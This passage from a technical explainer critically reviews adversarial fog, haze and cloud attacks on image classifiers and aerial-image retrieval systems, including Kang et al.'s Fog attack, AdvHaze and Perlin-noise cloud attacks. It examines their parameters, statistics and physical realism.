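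Anyone who reproduces the attack also has to set the right step size. In the README for their released code, Kang and colleagues have the user enter it. Both of their examples are for other attacks and use a step size of 1, which would be about 450 times too large for fog. Ecosyste.ms' *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests*, a list of user reports about that code, includes an open report titled "Step size for snow and fog attacks". Another open report, judging by its title, is about trained networks whose robustness does not match the paper's results. The titles do not prove an error, but I would not copy the published accuracies without rerunning the attack.

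### Why a random target makes a network look better

A classifier gives every class a raw score before it computes probabilities, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a chow chow scores 6 for "chow chow", 4 for "Pomeranian" and −1 for "teapot", and fog of a given strength can change the gap between any two scores by at most 3.

An untargeted attack only has to push the score for "chow chow" below that of one other class. The nearest, "Pomeranian", is 2 behind, so the attack succeeds. A targeted attack that happens to aim at "teapot" has to close a gap of 7 and fails. It may still push "chow chow" below "Pomeranian" by accident, but its loss doesn't specifically reward that. Unless that happens, the network's answer stays correct and the picture counts towards its accuracy.

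Kang and colleagues use 100 classes, so a randomly chosen target is the nearest wrong class for only about one picture in 99. There is no simple way to convert their accuracies into the accuracies an untargeted attack with the same fog would give.

Targeted attacks can be very strong if the attacker aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps whichever result works, but this takes several times as much computation. When Kaufmann and colleagues added targeted runs to an untargeted pixel attack, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained to resist such attacks fell from 37.9% to 33.8%.

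### How strong the fog gets

Kang and colleagues evaluate fog at strengths of 128, 256, 512, 2048, 4096 and 8192, which they set using a procedure they apply to every attack.

The weakest setting is the largest strength at which a network trained against the attack scores within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network scores on clean pictures. For fog this is 128, where the trained network gets 85.8% right. At 256 it gets 83.8%, just outside the margin.

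At 8192 the trained network still gets 64.7% right, far above the 25% cut-off, so the scale must have ended there because the pictures started to confuse people. Fog apparently becomes too thick for people well before a network trained on it fails. The top of the scale therefore depends on a judgement about what counts as confusing. A stricter standard would have ended the scale at 4096 or lower, and a looser one would have extended it past 8192.

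Doubling from 128 to 8192 gives seven strengths. The procedure keeps the six at which the trained network's accuracies come closest to those under the L-infinity attack, and for fog it drops 1024. The accuracies match well at the four weakest settings kept and poorly at the other two. Networks trained against the L-infinity attack fall to 12.9% accuracy at that attack's largest size.

The README lists the strengths without a unit, so it is less clear what a strength of 8192 does to the picture. The step size does not depend on the strength, which suggests that the strength sets the amount of fog rather than the range of the random numbers. The attack may use the ImageNet-C blend with pixel values from 0 to 255. The photograph would then keep 255/(255 + strength) of its contrast, or 67% at a strength of 128 and 3% at 8192.

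If so, the thickest fog in ImageNet-C would correspond to a strength of 765, and the three largest settings would go far beyond it. At 8192 the photograph would span only about eight brightness steps, so it would not be surprising that people struggle. But this is a guess based on the size of the numbers, and it is too weak to support conclusions about the attack.

### Random and optimized fog side by side

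Kang and colleagues cite their side-by-side pictures of random and optimized fog as evidence that their attack is a more rigorous test than random fog.

In the same figure's snow examples, the snowflakes became fainter during optimization, yet the light optimized snow did more harm than heavy random snow. So the search does not simply add as much weather as it can, and the placement of bright flakes matters more than their overall brightness.

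A simple calculation suggests why random fog so rarely produces a damaging pattern. If each of the 255 numbers in the first four passes could raise or lower the loss by up to one unit, and the effects added up, an attacker who set every number in the best direction would raise the loss by 255 units. With random numbers, the effects would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √(255/3), or 9 units. Even the best of 1,000 random fogs would reach only about 30. In practice, the numbers don't affect the loss equally and their effects don't simply add up, so the gap is probably smaller, but it should still be large.

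Kaufmann and colleagues measured this gap for the eight attacks in their main score. A random search that tried 1,000 settings per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while following the gradient reduced it to 7.2%. Fog is not one of the eight, but I expect a similar result for it because Snow, Gabor and several of the others also work by adjusting the numbers behind a pattern.

### What the 2023 revision changes

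Kang and colleagues include fog in their overall robustness score, which averages over six attacks. The 2023 revision by Kaufmann and colleagues replaces this with a score over eight attacks, chosen for diversity and for effectiveness across networks of different sizes. Fog is not among them. It is now one of eleven extra attacks, which they provide for tuning defences and for fuller evaluations. A good score on the revised benchmark is therefore not direct evidence that a network can handle optimized fog.

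The eight main attacks are these:

- Wood overlays rings like those in timber.
- Gabor overlays a stripy noise.
- Snow adjusts the brightness of individual flakes.
- JPEG alters the picture in its compressed form.
- Elastic warps the picture.
- Pixel makes blocks of the picture coarser.
- Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars.
- Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.

Of the other extra attacks, FBM (fractional Brownian motion) is the most similar to Fog. It overlays several layers of Perlin noise, a smooth pattern generated from random gradient vectors on a grid, and the attacker adjusts the vectors. The remaining nine are Blur, Edge, HSV (which changes colours), Klotski (which slides blocks around), Mix (which blends in a picture of another class), Polkadot, Prison, Texture and Whirlpool.

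Four of the nineteen attacks optimize the numbers behind a pattern that covers the picture. Their settings for ImageNet are:

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Limit: low, medium, high | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Numbers in the diamond-square algorithm | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 80 | 0.05 |
| FBM | Gradient vectors of the Perlin noise | 0.03, 0.06, 0.3 | 30 | 0.006 |
| Gabor | A sparse grid of values that a filter turns into stripes | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 100 | 0.0025 |
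| Wood | Inputs to a pattern of circular waves | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 80 | 0.005 |

The limits apply to the adjustable numbers, and each attack has its own scale. A limit of 0.3 therefore does not produce equally visible damage in Fog and in FBM. For the same reason, no one can convert a fog limit of 0.7 into one of the old strengths between 128 and 8192.

The search can move the fog numbers farther than before. Eighty steps of 0.05 add up to 4, so at the medium limit a number could cross its whole range, from −0.5 to 0.5, four times. In FBM the steps add up to only 0.18, so at the high limit a number that starts near zero cannot reach the end of its range. Kaufmann and colleagues tried many step sizes for each attack and kept the most effective.

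They also give fog settings for CIFAR-10, with 40 steps and limits from 0.3 to 0.5. The earlier code has no calibrated fog strengths for these small images, so all of Kang and colleagues' fog results come from ImageNet photographs.

Accuracies under fog from the two versions are not comparable. Kang and colleagues use 100 ImageNet classes and try to make the network choose a random wrong class. Kaufmann and colleagues use all 1,000 classes for their main ImageNet results, and their formula contains only the true class, so any mistake seems to count as a success. Both differences should make accuracy lower in Kaufmann and colleagues' version, even if the fog were the same.

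## How does an attacker tune transmission and airlight?

A noise field gives the attacker tens of thousands of numbers to adjust. If the attacker knows the depth of every pixel, the scattering formula, *H* = *I t* + *A*(1 − *t*), has only two: the airlight *A* and the scattering coefficient β, which sets the transmission *t* at each depth. The attacker can then try a dozen combinations and keep the one that works best, without computing a gradient. To get more control, the attacker has to let *A* and β vary across the photograph.

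### Trying combinations of thickness and airlight

Ozdag, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, looked for the least visible fog that changes a classifier's answer. They used street photographs from Cityscapes and estimated depth from its stereo pairs, in which nearer objects shift more between the left and right images. A standard matching algorithm measures this shift, the disparity, at every pixel, and a filter smooths the result. The transmission is then exp(−thickness/disparity), so distant objects fade most. The thickness parameter replaces β, but it also absorbs the constants that relate disparity to distance, so it cannot be converted into metres of visibility.

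For each photograph, they recorded the label that Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, gave to the clear left picture. They then added fog with several combinations of thickness and airlight, and ran Inception on each foggy version. Among the versions that got a different label, they kept the one most similar to the clear picture.

They measured similarity by peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

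PSNR = 20 log₁₀(*D* / RMSE)

*D* is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the two pictures. A higher PSNR, measured in decibels (dB), means a smaller difference, and halving the RMSE adds about 6 dB.

Ozdag and colleagues list 62 photographs whose label changed, of which Inception had originally classified 20 as cars, 22 as traffic lights and 20 as bikes. The PSNR ranges from 8.6 dB, a typical pixel change of 95 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, to 21.4 dB, or 22 steps. The median is about 11.5 dB, or 68 steps. An attack limited to changing each value by 10 steps always has a PSNR above 28 dB, so even the subtlest of these fogs is a large change by the usual standards.

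The list contains only four thicknesses (0.07, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15) and three airlights (0.6, 0.8 and 1.0). A finer search would probably have found fainter fog for many of the photographs. The airlight is 1.0, the brightest value, in 42 of the 62 photographs. Dimmer fog presumably failed on those 42, because it usually changes a street scene less and the search would have selected it if it had worked.

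Ozdag and colleagues don't report how many photographs they tried. The 62 could be nearly all of them or a small fraction, so it is hard to say how dangerous such fog is.

ImageNet's labels also fit street scenes poorly. Each picture has one label, usually for its main object, but a street scene may contain cars, bikes and traffic lights together. In fog, the predicted label changed from "traffic light" to "minivan" for one photograph and to "tow truck" for another, and either new label could be correct. Other changes are clearly mistakes. Nine of the foggy streets were classified as ships, submarines, scuba divers or lakeshores, perhaps because ImageNet's pictures of those things also have large, pale, featureless areas.

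### The AdvHaze problem

Gao and colleagues replaced the search with gradients and applied it to ordinary ImageNet photographs, which have no second camera view. Their attack, AdvHaze, gets a depth *d*(*x*) for each pixel *x* from MiDaS, the same single-photograph depth estimator that Kar and colleagues used for fog 3D. The hazy picture is

*H*(*x*) = *I*(*x*) exp(−β(*x*) *d*(*x*)) + *A*(*x*) (1 − exp(−β(*x*) *d*(*x*))).

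The attacker keeps the depths fixed and solves a constrained problem:

maximize *L*( *f*(*H*), *y* ) over *A* and β,

subject to |*A*(*x*) − *A*₀| < ε_A and |β(*x*) − β₀| < ε_β at every pixel.

As before, *L* is the cross-entropy loss, *f* the classifier and *y* the true label. The starting values are *A*₀ = 0.9 and β₀ = 0.1. At each pixel, *A* has the same value for red, green and blue, because separate values would produce coloured haze.

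The paper has two versions of the attack. The homogeneous version uses one *A* and one β for the whole photograph, so the attacker adjusts two numbers, as in the search by Ozdag and colleagues. The inhomogeneous version gives each pixel its own *A* and β. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker adjusts 100,352 numbers, more than the 65,535 in the Fog attack's noise field.

If every pixel's numbers could move independently, the haze would look like noise. Gao and colleagues therefore put a blur inside the formula. The attacker adjusts two raw maps, *A*′ and β′, and a Gaussian filter turns each into the smooth map that generates the haze. A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, in which nearby pixels count most. The limits ε_A and ε_β apply to the smoothed maps. (*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* also uses a Gaussian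 filter, but applies it to the fog mask after each update.)

The slope for each raw number is then a weighted average over its neighbourhood, so the blur restricts the attacker much as the coarse numbers of a noise field do. It averages out chessboard patterns but keeps differences between large areas. For example, the attacker can still thicken the haze on the left of a picture and thin it on the right, with a gradual transition between them.

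### Ten steps with momentum

Both versions use the same update, which Gao and colleagues took from an existing noise attack:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjustable numbers, and scale it to a standard size.
2. Add it to a running total of the gradients from earlier steps.
3. Move each number by 0.01, up if its entry in the total is positive and down if it is negative.

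The attacker repeats this ten times. The running total of gradients, called the "momentum", stops one unusual gradient from reversing the direction in which a value is changing. A momentum setting below 1 would make older gradients count less, but here it is 1.0, so all ten count equally.

Ten steps of 0.01 can move each parameter by at most 0.1, so *A*, which starts at 0.9, stays between 0.8 and 1.0, and β, which starts at 0.1, stays between 0 and 0.2. The limits ε_A and ε_β may narrow these ranges, but Gao and colleagues do not state them. They also do not state the width of the blur, which matters a good deal for reasons covered in the comparison with noise attacks.

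Step 3 uses only the sign of the slope, so a number with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a large slope. This makes the attack fast, but it also changes *A* and β in parts of the picture where changing them has little effect.

### Where the attacker has leverage

Differentiating the scattering formula gives the effect of each number on a pixel. For the airlight,

d*H*/d*A* = 1 − *t*.

For the scattering coefficient, note that *t* = exp(−β*d*) falls at the rate *d t* as β rises. The object's light then drops by *d t I* and the fog's light grows by *d t A*, so

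d*H*/dβ = *d t* (*A* − *I*).

The table applies this to a dark pixel of brightness 0.2, with *A* = 0.9 and β = 0.1. The last two columns show how much the brightness changes, on a scale from 0 to 255, when the attacker raises one number by 0.01.

| Depth | Transmission | Raise *A* by 0.01 | Raise β by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
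| 30 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The attacker can't alter an object right in front of the lens, because there is no fog between it and the camera. In a close-up of a beetle, for example, the attacker can alter little except the background. At long distances, changing β has no effect because the fog already hides everything, but changing *A* still brightens or darkens the fog.

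Between these extremes, β is the stronger control. The product *d t* is largest at *d* = 1/β, which is depth 10 here, or about a third of the visibility distance. At any depth, β has no effect where the object is as bright as the airlight, because *A* − *I* is zero. Thicker fog in front of a white wall or a pale sky, for example, only replaces the object's light with equally bright airlight. If the object is brighter than the airlight, more fog makes the pixel darker.

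The same formula limits anyone who tries to measure fog from photographs. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, recovered β and the airlight from video filmed in real fog. They derived matching slopes for their fitting procedure and concluded that an object about as bright as the airlight provides very little information about β, so they give such objects less weight.

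### Two numbers against two maps

Gao and colleagues attacked four classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and on NIPS 2017, a set of 1,000 images from a competition on adversarial examples. The table gives white-box success rates.

| Classifier | ImageNet, two numbers | ImageNet, maps | NIPS 2017, two numbers | NIPS 2017, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.9% | 99.2% | 6.3% | 99.9% |
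| ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 99.5% | 11.8% | 99.6% |
| Inception-V3 | 8.2% | 96.4% | 15.3% | 99.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.1% | 99.95% | 17.4% | 99.9% |

They define the success rate as the number of misclassified images divided by the total. The total is presumably the images that all four classifiers label correctly when clear. It can't be every image, because each classifier gets more than a fifth of clean ImageNet images wrong, so a rate of 2.9% over all of them would mean that haze improved the classifier. The NIPS 2017 percentages for all four classifiers also match whole numbers of images out of 701.

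Tuning the two numbers adds very little to the attack's low success rates. Haze tuned against one of the other three classifiers fools DenseNet-161 on 2.0 to 2.4% of ImageNet photographs, almost as often as haze tuned against DenseNet-161 itself. For MobileNet-V2, the rate is 6.1 to 7.4% with haze tuned against another classifier and 9.1% with haze tuned against MobileNet-V2 itself. Most of these errors seem to come from the presence of haze, whatever its exact settings. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the haze fools each classifier before tuning, which would show whether this is right.

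Ten sign steps may also miss the worst pair of values. Trying every *A* from 0.8 to 1.0 and every β from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01 would find the most damaging uniform haze on that grid, and takes only 441 runs of the classifier per photograph. The published rates for two numbers are therefore lower limits for this range of haze. They don't contradict the results of Ozdag and colleagues, whose uniform settings worked because the fog could be very thick.

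With maps, the attack succeeds almost every time. In one published example, ResNet-50's prediction changes from "lakeside" to "alp", though both labels could suit a photograph of a mountain lake. But ambiguous labels can explain at most a small part of a success rate this high.

The comparison omits unoptimized patchy haze. Replacing two numbers with maps makes the haze uneven and also gives the attacker a hundred thousand numbers to tune. Testing random smooth maps with the same limits would separate these effects. The tuning is probably responsible for most of the increase, since random noise fields do far less harm than optimized ones, but the experiment would take little effort.

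### Fooling a classifier the attacker didn't use

On ImageNet, haze whose maps are tuned against one classifier also fools another on 19.6 to 46.2% of photographs. The lowest rates, 19.6 to 27.2%, all come from testing haze tuned against Inception-V3 on the other three classifiers. Uniform haze transfers at 2.0 to 7.4%, so the transferred errors are mostly due to the pattern rather than to haze in general.

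The strongest competitor was the original momentum attack, which adds noise to the pixels. Across the twelve pairings of a source classifier with a different target, haze beats noise in three on ImageNet and seven on NIPS 2017. The three ImageNet wins all have Inception-V3 as the target, and the largest gap is 41.8% against 32.4%, with haze tuned on MobileNet-V2. When the ImageNet attacks are transferred from DenseNet-161 to ResNet-50, noise succeeds on 71.1% of photographs and haze on 45.2%.

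Gao and colleagues also checked whether haze and noise fool classifiers on the same photographs. For each pair of attacks, they divided the number of images on which both transferred by the number on which at least one did. The overlap between haze and noise was usually low, especially for attacks tuned on Inception-V3, and they suggest combining the two kinds of attack.

The suggestion may be right, but the overlap supports it less strongly than it appears to, because the measure falls whenever one attack succeeds more often than the other. When attacks built on Inception-V3 are transferred to DenseNet-161 on NIPS 2017, haze succeeds on 29.4% of images and the repeated noise attack without momentum on 8.1%. Even if haze fooled the classifier on every image that noise did, the overlap could not exceed 0.28.

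### Does the haze look natural?

Gao and colleagues scored their pictures with NIQE, a measure of image quality that is "blind", meaning that it doesn't compare a picture with its original as PSNR does. NIQE measures how far the statistics of a picture's small patches are from those of undistorted natural photographs, and it needs no human ratings. Lower scores mean better quality.

The table shows the range across the four classifiers on ImageNet. The noise attacks are the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues and three iterative versions of it.

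| Attack | Success rate | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| One-step noise | 79–94% | 16.3–34.7 |
| Repeated noise | 98–100% | 4.8–5.3 |
| Repeated noise with momentum | 98–100% | 7.2–10.3 |
| The same, with smoothed gradients | 98–100% | 4.9–5.0 |
| Recolouring | 92–99% | 5.0 |
| Haze, two numbers | 3–9% | 5.0 |
| Haze, maps | 96–100% | 5.7 |

Haze made with maps scores better on NIQE than the one-step and momentum attacks but slightly worse than the other three successful ones. These scores therefore don't support the view that haze is the most natural of these changes. Gao and colleagues base that view on example pictures, in which the noise attacks leave strange textures and recolouring turns some leaves red. They also point out that NIQE is imperfect, since the attack with smoothed gradients leaves blotches that people easily notice and still scores about 5.

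NIQE is particularly poor at measuring haze because it evens out local brightness and contrast, which a smooth veil changes, before computing its statistics. Two pictures with very different amounts of haze could therefore score about the same. The attack's main requirement is that the true label stays recognizable to people. Asking people to name the object in each hazy picture would test this, but Gao and colleagues report no such study.

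### The comparison with noise is uneven

The noise attacks in these experiments could change each colour value by at most 10 steps on the 0–255 scale. The haze attack has no such limit, so it could make larger changes.

The brightness of the dark pixel at depth 10 changes by about 2.6 per unit of β, so a linear estimate is that changing β by 0.1 shifts it by roughly 0.26, or 66 of 255 brightness steps. Because the true relationship is curved, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 brightens the pixel by 42 steps, while lowering it to 0 darkens the pixel by 113. Raising or lowering *A* by 0.1 brightens or darkens it by 16 steps. These changes are measured from the starting haze, not from the clear image.

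The size of the mismatch depends on the depth scale. MiDaS estimates which parts of a photograph are nearer or farther, not their distance in metres, and Gao and colleagues don't say how they scaled its output. If the farthest pixel has a depth of 1 instead of 30, the starting haze removes at most a tenth of the contrast, and a change of 0.1 in β moves a distant dark pixel by about 16 steps, which is still more than 10. The poor results for uniform haze are weak evidence that the depths were fairly small.

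This problem is common in work with estimated depth. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) rescales the estimated depth in each image and then uses β values from 0.4 to 3.6. It attributes the difference from other studies' values more to depth scaling and how the images are made than to denser fog. A β of 0.1 in one paper may therefore represent thicker fog than a β of 1 in another.

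Newer depth estimators give distances in metres, which would fix this. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use one of them, Depth Pro, to add fog to single photographs, including everyday non-driving pictures. On a driving dataset with measured distances, Depth Pro's average relative error was about 15%, and 81% of its per-pixel estimates were within 25% of the true value. With such depths, an attacker could state the permitted fog as a range of visibilities, and readers could judge whether the range is reasonable.

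When several attacks succeed on nearly every photograph, their success rates don't show which is strongest. Lowering the limits on how much the attacks can change the image until the rates fall would be more informative. The transfer results are also hard to compare, since larger changes generally transfer better.

If the Gaussian filter is narrow, the haze could also contain a fine texture about as strong as the noise attacks are allowed to add, and that texture might cause much of the attack's effect. A wide filter would rule this out. Suppose the filter has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and the attacker moves each raw β′ up or down by 0.1 independently of its neighbours. The blur averages out most of this, but fluctuations of about 0.009 in β remain, and at depth 10 they change the dark pixel by about 6 steps. More of the pattern would survive in the real attack, where neighbouring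 slopes are related because they pass through the blur too. The same doubt applies to the last few passes of the Fog attack.

### How well the formula fits real fog

AdvHaze uses a physical formula, which gives it a basis for claiming realism that a noise field lacks, but only to the extent that the formula fits real fog.

In the formula, the light that the fog adds is a sum over thin slices of air. A slice at distance *s* sends light towards the camera at a rate of *A*β per metre, and a share exp(−β*s*) of it gets through the fog in between. Adding the slices from the camera to the object gives *A*(1 − exp(−β*d*)). According to *DehazeNeRF* (2023), a method for reconstructing scenes from hazy photographs, this sum assumes that density and airlight are uniform, that the fog emits no light and absorbs almost none, and that light scatters only once on its way to the camera.

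Giving each pixel its own β is mostly consistent with the scattering model. If the density varies along a line of sight but the airlight doesn't, the sum of attenuated scene light and airlight keeps the same form, with β as the average density between the camera and the object. But neighbouring lines of sight pass through almost the same air, so real maps of β should be smooth wherever the depth is smooth.

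Measurements broadly agree with the formula. In a 30-metre fog chamber, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, photographed panels that reflected 5, 50 and 90% of the light. In denser fog the dark panel got brighter, the bright panel got darker and the middle one stayed about the same, as the factor *A* − *I* predicts.

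A car's headlights lit the scene, and the panels were often only partly inside the beam. To match brightness to distance, Bijelic and colleagues had to adjust the exact curve by giving the airlight its own coefficient, separate from the one for the object's light, and shifting the distances. The adjusted formula fitted very well over the range where the headlights reached the panels, but it had four free parameters, so a good fit isn't a strong test of it. The formula is also meant for daylight, which makes headlights a hard case for it, as the lamps were in SynFog's chamber.

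Daylight fog outdoors is closer to what AdvHaze imitates. Ding and colleagues drove around the Edinburgh area with a stereo camera and recorded 52 foggy sequences, about 34,000 frames. As the car approaches an object, the camera sees it through less fog, and they fitted the formula to the resulting change in the object's brightness. The fitted values of β separated thin fog from thick fog better than earlier methods did. β also rose in a sequence where the car entered a thicker patch and fell in another where the fog gradually cleared.

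This evidence is encouraging for the formula, but it is qualitative. Nobody can measure the true β along every line of sight on an open road, so Ding and colleagues could only check that their values matched how the pictures looked. They also found that real foggy skies aren't uniform in colour, particularly at dawn, and that β differs slightly between colours. Red light tended to fade fastest in their thicker fog, and blue light in their thinner fog. AdvHaze uses the same β and *A* for red, green and blue.

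Applying the formula to pixel values causes a larger error. The formula describes radiance, the amount of light that reaches the camera, but cameras convert light into pixel values using a curve that brightens dark tones. In simulated data with a true β of 0.025, Ding and colleagues found that fitting the formula to pixel values always gave a higher β than fitting it to radiance.

To estimate the effect on a single pixel, suppose a camera raises the amount of light to the power 1/2.2, a typical curve. Converting the worked pixel's 0.2 and its airlight of 0.9 back to light, mixing them with *t* = 0.37 and converting the result to a pixel value gives 0.74. AdvHaze and nearly all synthetic fog mix the pixel values directly, which gives 0.64. The difference is 24 steps, more than twice the largest change the noise attacks could make. The direct method would need a β of about 0.146 instead of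 0.1 to reach 0.74. Real fog of a given density therefore hides dark objects at shorter distances than the artificial version does.

AdvHaze's starting values are at the bright, thick end of measured values. Mohamed and Huang averaged the airlight in over 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog from two datasets and got 0.64 for one and 0.86 for the other, both below AdvHaze's starting value of 0.9. The red, green and blue averages were nearly equal, which supports the choice of grey haze. If the depths were in metres, the attack would start from a visibility of 30 metres and could vary it within one picture from perfectly clear air to 15 metres.

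Real fog may seldom vary that much within one view. Ding and colleagues assume fog is uniform over the stretch of road the camera has recently seen, though not over a whole drive, and their method worked even where the density changed noticeably along the route. This doesn't rule out sharper patches. Estimating β requires views of the same object from several known distances, so a single photograph of real fog can't provide a β map to compare with those from AdvHaze.

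## How do Perlin-noise fog and cloud attacks on aerial images work?

An attack on aerial photographs can work without the per-pixel depth that AdvHaze needs, because all the ground in a picture is at nearly the same distance from the aircraft or satellite. The effect of fog or cloud then depends mostly on where the thick patches are, which a noise field can describe. Recent attacks on aerial images build this field from Perlin noise, which Ken Perlin developed in the 1980s to make computer-generated film images look less mechanical.

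Two of these attacks target image classifiers. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses only the classifier's outputs to search for a cloud that causes misclassification. FogFool, the attack in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, uses the classifier's gradients.

### How Perlin noise is made

The diamond-square algorithm assigns random numbers to points and averages between them. Perlin noise starts from random arrows, called gradient vectors, one at each corner of a square grid. (They are slopes of the noise field and have nothing to do with the gradient of the loss.) The value at a pixel comes from the four corners of its grid cell:

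1. For each corner, take the displacement from the corner to the pixel.
2. Compute the dot product of this displacement and the corner's arrow: multiply the horizontal parts, multiply the vertical parts, and add the two results. It is positive if the pixel lies on the side the arrow points to, and negative if it lies behind.
3. Blend the four dot products, giving nearer corners more weight.

The weights come from the function 6*s*⁵ − 15*s*⁴ + 10*s*³, where *s* runs from 0 at one side of the cell to 1 at the other. The function is flat at both ends, which prevents visible creases between cells. A quarter of the way across the cell, the far side gets only about 10% of the weight.

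In a cell with sides of length 1, the bottom-left arrow might point right, the bottom-right arrow up, the top-right arrow left and the top-left arrow down. At the cell's centre, each dot product is then 0.5, and so is their average, so the centre is bright. If an attacker reverses the top-right arrow, its dot product becomes −0.5 and the average falls to 0.25, which darkens the centre. The reversal affects only the four cells that meet at that corner.

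One grid gives blobs of a single size. For a more natural texture, programmers add several layers, called octaves, each with a finer grid and a smaller weight. FogFool uses six octaves, each with half the cell width and half the weight of the one before, so the coarsest has 51% of the total weight and the finest has 1.6%.

### Perlin patterns as small perturbations

Researchers used Perlin noise to attack image classifiers before they used it as adversarial fog. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) added Perlin patterns to ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They passed the noise through a sine function, which turns gradual changes into many sharp bands, so the pattern looks more like marbling than fog.

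Four numbers control the pattern: two wavelengths, the number of octaves and the frequency of the sine. When these numbers were drawn at random, without any optimization, Inception v3 misclassified 57.7% of the photographs under the median pattern. It misclassified 27.0% under random pixel noise of the same size and 22.3% with no attack.

Co and colleagues then searched the four numbers separately for each photograph. They used Bayesian optimization, which statistically estimates which settings will work and tries the most promising one next. With at most 100 queries (runs of the classifier) per photograph, the search succeeded on 91.6% of the photographs, after an average of seven queries. Random settings also reached 91.6% when given 1,000 tries per photograph, but took an expected 36 queries per success.

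In *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021) tested two related patterns with a limit of about 12 steps. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise that uses a grid of triangles, and Worley noise forms cells around random points. Without any search, Simplex patterns made an Inception network misclassify about half of ImageNet's validation photographs, and Worley patterns about 60%.

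### Searching for a cloud with the classifier's outputs

Ma and colleagues drop the pixel limit and make the pattern look like cloud. They use five Perlin grids, from 4 by 4 cells to 64 by 64. A grid of *n* by *n* cells has (*n* + 1)² corners, each with one arrow, so the five grids have 5,709 arrows in total. That is a lot to search without gradients.

They therefore trained a generative network to turn 52 numbers into all five grids of arrows, using 5,000 random grids of each size as training data. A second network was trained to distinguish the generated grids from the random ones, which pushed the generator towards arrows that make ordinary Perlin noise. Five more numbers set the weight of each grid and one sets the cloud's thickness, so the attacker searches over 58 numbers.

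The resulting mask *M* gives the cloud's opacity at each pixel. The attacked image is the clear image times 1 − *M*, plus the cloud's colour times *M*. The thickness setting runs from 0.1 to 0.65, so at least 35% of the ground's light gets through even at the densest point.

The search uses differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates by recombining them:

1. Draw 100 random settings of the 58 numbers.
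2. Build a rival to each candidate. Pick three members of the population, and add half the difference between two of them to the third. Take about 80% of the rival's numbers from this mixture and the rest from the candidate.
3. Render both clouds, run the classifier on each picture and keep the one with the lower score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier errs or the attack has used 3,000 queries.

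The score is the probability of the true class plus 0.25 times the mean squared change in the pixels. The second term hardly limits how much the cloud can change the image, and the limit on thickness matters much more. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical change of 51 steps out of 255 adds only 0.01 to the score, the same as one percentage point of probability.

Ma and colleagues attacked eight classifiers on two collections of aerial photographs. UCM (UC Merced Land Use) has 2,100 pictures of 21 kinds of scene, such as harbours and golf courses. NWPU-RESISC45 (NWPU below) has 45 kinds, but they removed the "cloud" class, which left 30,800 pictures. The success rates count only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

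| | UCM | NWPU |
|---|---|---|
| Average success of the cloud attack | 90.72% | 94.73% |
| Average queries per success | 207 | 149 |
| Average success of Square Attack | 98.74% | 99.81% |
| Average queries per success | 229 | 98 |

Square Attack is a black-box attack that changes blocks of pixels by at most 13 steps. It succeeds more often than the cloud, but leaves coloured blocks and stripes that a person would notice. Ma and colleagues argue that the cloud looks natural, and give example pictures as evidence.

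### How much does the search add?

The query counts are low for a population of 100. An average of 149 means that at least half of the successful attacks on NWPU took fewer than 300 queries, or three rounds. The first 100 queries are random clouds, so many of the damaging clouds must be random draws or close variants of them.

A typical random cloud could still be harmless. If each random cloud had an independent 5% chance of fooling the classifier on a given picture, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed would be 99.4%. The chances are not independent, because some pictures are much harder to attack than others, but trying many clouds clearly helps. Running 3,000 random clouds per picture would show how much the evolution adds, but Ma and colleagues report no such run.

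A cloud tuned on one classifier fooled another on 25 to 56% of UCM images and 34 to 83% of NWPU images. These transfer results have the same gap, since some of the errors would also occur under an untuned cloud of the same thickness.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, did include untuned clouds, though their attack, CloudWeb, has a different goal. It targets retrieval systems, which compare an aerial picture with a store of texts and return the closest matches. The attacker tries to bring up texts about weather. Differential evolution searches just five numbers: severity, opacity, haze strength, softness of the edges and the random seed of the cloud's texture. On a retrieval network called GeoRSCLIP, the results for 700 pictures were:

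| Picture | Closest text changed | Weather text among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 0.7% |
| Random cloud-like noise | 66.6% | 5.6% |
| Same kind of cloud, not optimized | 80.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimized cloud | 89.9% | 43.3% |

The cloud itself causes most of the general disruption. Optimization matters far more when the attacker wants a particular wrong result, though the benefit varies. On RemoteCLIP, another retrieval network, optimization raised the last figure only from 6.4% to 8.6%.

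In retrieval, a slight shift can change which of many similar texts ranks first, but the same shift may not change the answer of a classifier with 21 or 44 distinct classes. The first column therefore probably overstates how much random cloud affects a classifier.

### FogFool, step by step

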